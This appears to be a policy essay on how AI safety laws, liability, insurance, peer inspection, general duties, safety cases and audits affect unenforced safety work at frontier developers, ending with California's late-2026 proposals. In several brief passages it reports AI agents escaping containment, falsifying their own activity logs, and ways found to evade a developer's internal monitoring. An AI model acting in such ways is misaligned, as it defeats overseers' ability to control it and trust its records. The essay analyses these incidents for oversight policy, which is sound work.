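According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures suggest that AI has eased the shortage of programmers, but they do not show how many of the company's programmers work on safety or how it divides its computing power between safety and products.

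People outside the companies can test the prediction about resources only if the companies disclose staff numbers and computing time for each main safety task, both before and after January 2026.

### What a testing deadline displaced

Anthropic's records contain one example of a fixed requirement displacing other safety work. Its first voluntary policy required a full round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, with an earlier round if its models advanced enough. It had found that the shorter deadline "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing and better methods.

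Suppose each round occupies a team for six weeks. Four rounds a year take 24 weeks and leave 28 for improving the tests, while two rounds leave 40. In the two-task model, γ is positive because the same people do both tasks, so time spent on one is unavailable for the other.

Anthropic reports in its first-year review that it completed one set of evaluations three days late, and says the delay let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A test without them can make a dangerous model look safe. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

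This is direct evidence that some safety work displaced other safety work. However, no agency could fine Anthropic for missing the deadline, so the evidence shows the effect of a measurable commitment rather than a legal penalty. Anthropic was also justifying a looser rule, and it published no figures for the hours spent to support its account.

California may have avoided the same problem by letting companies depart from SB 53's three-month schedule for summaries of their internal risks. A regulator that insisted on that schedule might get more frequent but lower-quality assessments.

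### Safety work that no law required

Companies sometimes do more than either a law or their own rules demand. In May 2025, months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic applied stronger protections to a new model although it had not yet decided that they were necessary. It did this partly to be ready and partly to start improving the protections.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The company had concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring a formal safety argument. But that conclusion was becoming harder to reach with confidence, so the company had promised to write such reports for all its more capable models. A company that only wanted to avoid burdensome duties would have stopped after concluding that the model was below the threshold.

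SB 53 may not cover most of Anthropic's recent models. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less. California would not require a report when such a model is released, but Anthropic says it publishes detailed safety documents when it launches new models. The EU's strictest duties start at a threshold ten times lower, so many of these models may still face enforcement there.

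Outside reviews are further evidence of voluntary work, and they also show how good that work is. METR's October 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

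That reason for confidence is fragile because abilities are improving quickly. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Published documents alone may therefore make safety work look better than it is.

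The review supports the view that alignment work falls short of what society needs. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic spent too little, since no company yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, however much it spends. The review contains no sign that a legal duty took resources away from alignment work.

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research test its internal monitoring for three weeks. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs with its most capable models. But METR published these findings after the attack on Hugging Face and while California was investigating, so expected penalties may have influenced OpenAI more than Anthropic.

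### Other reasons to neglect long-term work

Long-term safety research could be underfunded even if no agency enforced other safety work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says AI developers may invest too little in it partly because the initial costs are high and competitors also benefit. Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would cut expected losses by $20 million at each of five developers. Together they would save $100 million, but a developer that paid for the project alone would lose $30 million. Unless they share the cost, none will fund it.

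Trout also cites the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders in a young industry. He favours a form of compulsory insurance and works at a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His arguments don't depend on that interest, though, and Anthropic says something similar about its own work. It hopes that publishing its roadmap will help it prioritise safety tasks that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

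A company that expects dangerous AI soon also has a reason to prefer quick results. If it thinks there is a 70% chance such systems will arrive within five years, a five-year research project has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. A less ambitious 18-month project may do more good. Choosing it would reduce long-term research, but the company might be putting its safety effort where it helps most.

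On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team, which studies what happens inside AI models, would move away from trying to explain models completely and favour safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic was already building monitors based on such tools for its production systems, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

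None of the team's stated reasons concerned a regulator. But anyone who counted hours of long-term research at Anthropic would see a fall only four months after the European Commission gained its power to fine, and could easily mistake that fall for crowding out.

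## What can reach a risk that no specific rule covers

A company that fears a lawsuit, wants to keep its customers and staff, or hopes to avoid a stricter law may do safety work that no agency enforces. Legislators can also write broad duties that cover hazards nobody has listed. Each of these pressures helps more if it raises the company's own gain from the unenforced work (*w*₂ in the two-task model), and less if it gives extra tasks to the people who do that work.

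Suppose an insurer offers the chemical company a discount for a good fault study. The discount makes the study more valuable to the company and adds little work for the engineers. If the insurer instead sends a long questionnaire that only those engineers can answer, they may spend less time on the study than before.

Private pressures have changed what firms do in other industries, but usually not by much. *Building Better Compliance* describes research by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton on why firms in several countries limited their environmental damage. Firms responded to markets, investors, neighbours and campaigners as well as to the law, and some went well beyond their legal duties. But the largest falls in pollution, 80% to 90% for certain discharges, followed regulation.

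### Lawsuits after an accident

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. In a negligence case the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, so the victim doesn't have to show that anyone broke a specific safety rule. In the well-known American case *T. J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. No law required radios and few tug owners supplied them, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

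An AI developer could lose a case over poor containment in the same way. Tort law also requires little paperwork in advance, so it takes little of researchers' time away from other work. Its main weakness is that a developer can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest harms.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when the harm was small but could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $1 million of damage, and such escapes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the developer could pay only $100 billion, $900 billion of that disaster would go uncompensated. The court would add one ten-thousandth of that $900 billion, or $90 million, to the $1 million.

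This would make the developer pay for the risk while it still could. But someone has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, and experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual harm would be constitutional, and this award would be 90 times that harm.

California has so far done little to strengthen liability for AI disasters, though ordinary negligence law still applies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the legislature traded away liability provisions while passing SB 53. An article in Tech Policy Press criticized the expert report behind the state's policy for not seriously discussing liability, and predicted that this would stall legislation until at least 2026.

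Lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for danger. If a fault study finds a serious problem that the company doesn't fix, the victims' lawyers can use the study against it. However, a court can find the company negligent for not looking, at least where other firms would have looked.

### Customers

A company that buys an AI model has its own reasons to want a safe one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

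In the model, the AI provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee, can add its own training, and competes with the others for travellers. More training data reduces the cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns. For example, if the cost is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, halving the cost takes four times as much data.

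Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The provider may invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. If $10 million of safety training would save the agencies $15 million, but the provider could recover only half of that through higher fees, the provider would lose $2.5 million on the training.

The paper covers lower-impact errors, "not catastrophic risks", which limits its relevance here. A travel agency soon hears about bad advice from a model, but it has no easy way to learn that the same model could help someone build a weapon, and most of the victims would be strangers. Customers could even have the same effect as the valve inspector, by drawing a developer's researchers towards the errors that customers notice. They are more likely to help with containment, since a business that lets AI agents use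 its computers has an obvious interest in whether the agents stay where they should.

### Insurers

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. They can inspect firms, charge careful firms less, refuse cover, or fund safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where firms take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

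Suppose a safeguard would cut a company's yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the insurer charges only the expected cost of claims. The table shows what the safeguard is worth to managers on the first $10 billion of losses if they give a distant loss a weight of 0.3, as in the earlier example.

| | Yearly value of the safeguard to managers |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $1.5 million |
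| The insurer checks for the safeguard and lowers the premium | $5 million |
| The insurer doesn't check | Nothing |

Insurance can turn a distant loss into a bill that managers see every year, but only if the insurer can recognise good safety work. Trout's critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged firms to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people who are not customers, because markets do least to prevent those. But ordinary policies typically exclude such risks, so Trout proposes making developers buy cover for them. Ideally they would buy it from one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would stop a developer from setting up its own insurer instead.

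With only one insurer, a developer could not switch to a less demanding one, as West Fertilizer seems to have done. A single insurer would also ask its questions only once, which would save researchers' time. But no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and an insurer that cannot price the risk cannot accurately reward a developer for reducing it.

### Employees

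Frontier developers depend on a small number of senior researchers, who can threaten to leave if they think the company is careless. This pressure adds almost no tasks, and it can raise the reward for safety work that no inspector sees, because the staff know whether the company is doing it.

Arguing for safety work from inside a company doesn't always succeed. Jan Leike co-led a team that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power. He resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. He moved to Anthropic, where the research could continue, but OpenAI lost an advocate for it.

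Staff can also warn the authorities. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. The law's special protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

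### Acting early to avoid a stricter law

Firms sometimes improve their conduct because they expect a law if they don't. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want a new rule must spend time and money to organise and lobby for it. An industry can voluntarily improve just enough that campaigning is no longer worth the effort.

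For example, suppose a strict law would give the public $100 million worth of protection and campaigning for it would cost $30 million, for a net gain of $70 million. If firms voluntarily provide slightly more than $70 million worth, nobody has a reason to campaign. If campaigning becomes easier and costs only $10 million, firms have to provide slightly more than $90 million worth. A more credible threat of regulation therefore leads to more voluntary work, though still less than the law would have required.

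Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that toxic releases by American industry fell more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, had grown. This is good evidence that firms respond to the threat of a law. However, the release figures were public, so campaigners could see whether firms had improved. A developer that wants to calm voters will get more credit for a published safety framework than for research that few voters could assess. The threat of a law may therefore favour visible safety work almost as strongly as a law does.

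### Companies that inspect one another

American nuclear operators did more than promise to improve. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the public reaction threatened the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that name. A company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them if a careless operator elsewhere had an accident.

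Within the year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other plants spends around two weeks watching how a plant works. The team judges the plant against the industry's best practice, which is usually more demanding than the government's rules. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives see how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

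INPO could rely on the government as a last resort, and peer pressure worked much better once the government had shown what could happen to a company that ignored it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its managers were to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

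Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but every American operator joined it, so there is no comparison group. The NRC had also tightened its rules, and operators were gaining experience. Peer inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

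Peer inspection takes experienced engineers away from their own plants, but they return knowing how other operators solved similar problems, which can make their usual safety work easier.

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' reasons to cooperate. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. But in 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how their plant worked. An AI developer would reveal its methods to a direct rival. A neutral body could employ the inspectors and keep each developer's methods secret, though it would need people who understand the most advanced models.

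Companies that make DNA to order show how much weaker a voluntary scheme can be without inspections. Some genetic sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus, so in 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders and customers. Screening costs money and can delay an order, and a customer who dislikes it can try a supplier that doesn't screen.

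In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers tested had provided material that screening should have stopped. This single test doesn't cover everything suppliers do, but it suggests that many were unprepared for an order they had promised or been advised to catch. The suppliers had no equivalent of INPO's visits, and no regulator could shut them down for poor screening.

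Governments have since moved towards compulsory screening. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement with better enforcement. That December the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening mandatory in the EU.

### A general duty to control serious hazards

A legislature can impose a general duty in advance to cover risks that no specific rule addresses. Since 1970, the general duty clause in American workplace law has required employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

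OSHA doesn't use the clause often. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause*, the agency issued 3,816 citations under it in the 1979 fiscal year, 533 in 1982, about 1,600 in 2010 and about 900 in 2018. The 2018 figure was roughly 1.5% of all violations OSHA cited that year, while a single rule on protecting workers from falls accounted for 11.6%.

One reason is that the clause is hard to enforce. OSHA has to prove that

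- a hazard existed in the workplace and employees were exposed to it
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
- the hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm
- a feasible measure would have removed or substantially reduced it.

Results in court have been mixed. Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024) describes two cases that OSHA won, one over a killer whale's attack on a trainer at SeaWorld and the other over violence by patients at a psychiatric hospital with incomplete safety measures. But a judge rejected a citation after an oil rig explosion, and the commission that reviews OSHA's decisions overturned another, issued after a roofer suffered heat stroke and died, because the agency had not shown that the heat was dangerous enough. Eric Conn, a lawyer who defends employers, told Safety+Health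 that employers beat general duty citations more often than citations under detailed rules.

The clause may also become narrower. In a notice published in the Federal Register (2025) on 1 July, OSHA proposed to stop using it against risks that are an intrinsic part of professional, athletic or entertainment work. Safety+Health's *In deregulation push, OSHA publishes one final rule and 25 proposed rules* reports that the proposal draws on the dissent of Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, in the SeaWorld case, which the court decided by two votes to one.

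Conn objects that OSHA sometimes uses the clause to avoid writing a proper rule. Richard Fairfax, who used to run OSHA's enforcement programmes, replies that rules can take decades. OSHA began updating its rule on walking surfaces in 1990 and finished in 2016. Fairfax also doubts that any set of rules could cover every present and future hazard, and he sees the heavy burden of proof as a useful check on the agency. The slowness of rulemaking is a strong argument for the clause in an industry like AI, where the technology can change several times before an agency finishes a rule.

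A general duty can discourage firms from studying their own hazards. OSHA can use an employer's internal memos and near-miss reports to prove that the employer recognised a hazard, so an honest report may help the agency win. But ignorance isn't a reliable defence, because the agency can also show that the hazard was well known in the industry or that any reasonable person would have noticed it. Research is most likely to be discouraged when a hazard is new and only one company has found it.

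Clean-air law imposes a similar duty on companies to identify hazards, design and maintain a safe site, and limit the damage from any chemical release. The Congressional Research Service describes this duty as one of three parts of the EPA's programme against catastrophic releases, along with a list of dangerous substances and a requirement to plan for accidents. According to the law firm Foley, the duty applies even to sites exempt from the planning rule. The EPA said in a 2020 decision that companies must keep up with recognised industry practice, so the duty can become stricter without a new law.

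The same decision confirmed that members of the public cannot sue a company for breaking this duty. An article on JD Supra explains that Congress ruled out such suits because the duty's wording is vague and leaves a lot to the enforcer's judgment. The EPA is therefore the main enforcer, and it did not enforce the duty at West before the explosion.

OSHA's clause protects only workers, so it could not simply be applied to AI. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 is closer to what an AI law would need, because it also requires employers to protect the public as far as is reasonably practicable.

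OSHA's test still suggests which AI safety work such a law could reach. Containment would probably qualify, because developers have acknowledged the hazard in their own documents and cutting a test system off from the internet is often feasible. Long-term alignment research would probably fail the final part of the test, because nobody can yet show that a particular research project would substantially reduce the danger. A general duty could therefore lead to enforcement of containment but not of alignment research.

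### Safety cases and outside audits

A regulator can put the burden of proof on a company by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator must accept an operator's safety case before the operator can run the platform.

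An AI developer's safety case might claim that the agents in a test cannot reach outside computers. The developer would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. These might be that the test machines have no internet connection, that the agents cannot get a password, and that someone would notice an escape attempt. If the developer had never tested whether an agent could fool the monitoring system, a reader could see that the last claim was not fully supported.

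This could strongly encourage unenforced safety work. A company that can't release a model until its argument is convincing benefits from any research that strengthens the argument, even if no rule mentions that research. As models become more dangerous, a convincing argument might depend on progress in alignment, and companies would then have a commercial reason to fund alignment research.

However, writing a good safety case takes the company's best experts, and a bad one is worth little. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A careful safety case would have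 found the fire hazard.

Someone outside the company therefore needs to look for holes in the argument. Auditors could do this, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, which suggests that changing how auditors are hired and paid can help. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

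Auditors in Gujarat could measure smoke and dust with standard instruments, but no instrument measures whether an AI model is safe, so an honest AI auditor might still rely on a checklist. California has at least started to address auditors' independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office describes two new state laws as the country's first standards for outside audits and assessments of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

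Another bill, the proposed Assure Act, would give auditors a closer view of AI companies' work. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on 7 December that the act would also extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Most of the incidents of 2026 happened before a model's release, when an auditor inside the company could see weak containment. But the auditor would also need regular help from the staff who run the tests.

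### Reporting near misses

SB 53's reporting rule doesn't clearly cover an escape that hurts nobody. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases. OpenAI told the EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation or require OpenAI to share what it had learned with other developers.

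An incident report is of limited use if the evidence is gone. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. This gap matters especially for AI agents, because the agents in the July incident falsified some of their own activity logs. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and that developers make it easier to trace an action to the agent that took it. Much of this work would also help alignment researchers.

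Developers may worry that a report will lead to a lawsuit, particularly since California used some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. GovAI proposes trying safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. American aviation has done something similar since the 1970s. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty.

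Safe harbours can make misconduct more profitable, as leniency does in Admati and colleagues' model. A pilot also has a personal reason to avoid crashing, while an AI developer may suffer little from an escape that harms someone else. A safe harbour for developers would be less risky if it covered only prompt reports of near misses and did not protect a company that let the same failure happen again. GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan a fix for each failure and having someone check that they carried it out.

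Reporting to several regulators could take staff time just after an incident, when the same people are trying to stop it. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California designate federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own, which developers could follow instead, according to the text on CounselStack. This would help only if the federal government adopted such rules, and it would not replace the separate reports that New York, Illinois and the EU require.

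### California's proposals of November 2026

Governor Newsom has proposed combining several of these measures. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a shutdown mechanism, like the one in SB 1047, for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November, two days after the state sued OpenAI (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They are not yet law.

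The table sets out the main proposals, with their likely effects on safety work.

| Proposal | Safety work it could bring under enforcement | What it might compete for |
|---|---|---|
| The state, not each company, sets baseline standards | Minimum levels of testing and containment | Little, if companies already meet them |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Evaluation and containment before release | Senior researchers and computing time |
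| Wider incident reporting | Investigation of escapes, depending on the threshold | Security staff just after an incident |
| Verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and emergency shutdown orders | Containment | Engineers who run the company's computers |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input | Limits on AI-run research | AI-assisted safety research, if the cap covers it |

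State-set standards would fix one of SB 53's main weaknesses, which is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Testing during development would also cover the period when OpenAI's agents escaped. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the proposals, said a developer's staff cafeteria currently gets more oversight than its AI models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

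The governor's summary does not mention a duty to do long-term alignment research, but the power to cap self-improvement could indirectly encourage some. If California let a company exceed the cap once it had shown that its methods were safe, research that helped it do so would become very valuable. A permanent cap would not have that effect. The details are still uncertain, since the governor's office describes a power to set a cap, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI describes a ban.

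The threat of a law is now fairly credible. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to act on the proposals that month and says companies should not "grade their own safety". If Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett are right, some developers will tighten their containment before the legislature votes. Safety groups have welcomed the plan, but Newsroom America's report relies on the governor's press releases and quotes no critics.

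*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others on how to implement SB 53, appeared eight days before the governor's proposals. It recommends building up the organisations that evaluate AI, making sure the government hears about serious incidents, and preparing for recursive self-improvement. It also warns that acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting can leave the public exposed. California's proposals would bring in stricter rules before SB 53 has been in force for much more than a year.

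Both plans need experts who can test a frontier model and judge a company's claims about it. Since working on Carnegie's report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another Anthropic and another OpenAI, which suggests that such experts are in demand. If new regulators and auditors recruit from the companies' safety teams, they could reduce the unenforced safety work there even if no manager decides to cut it.
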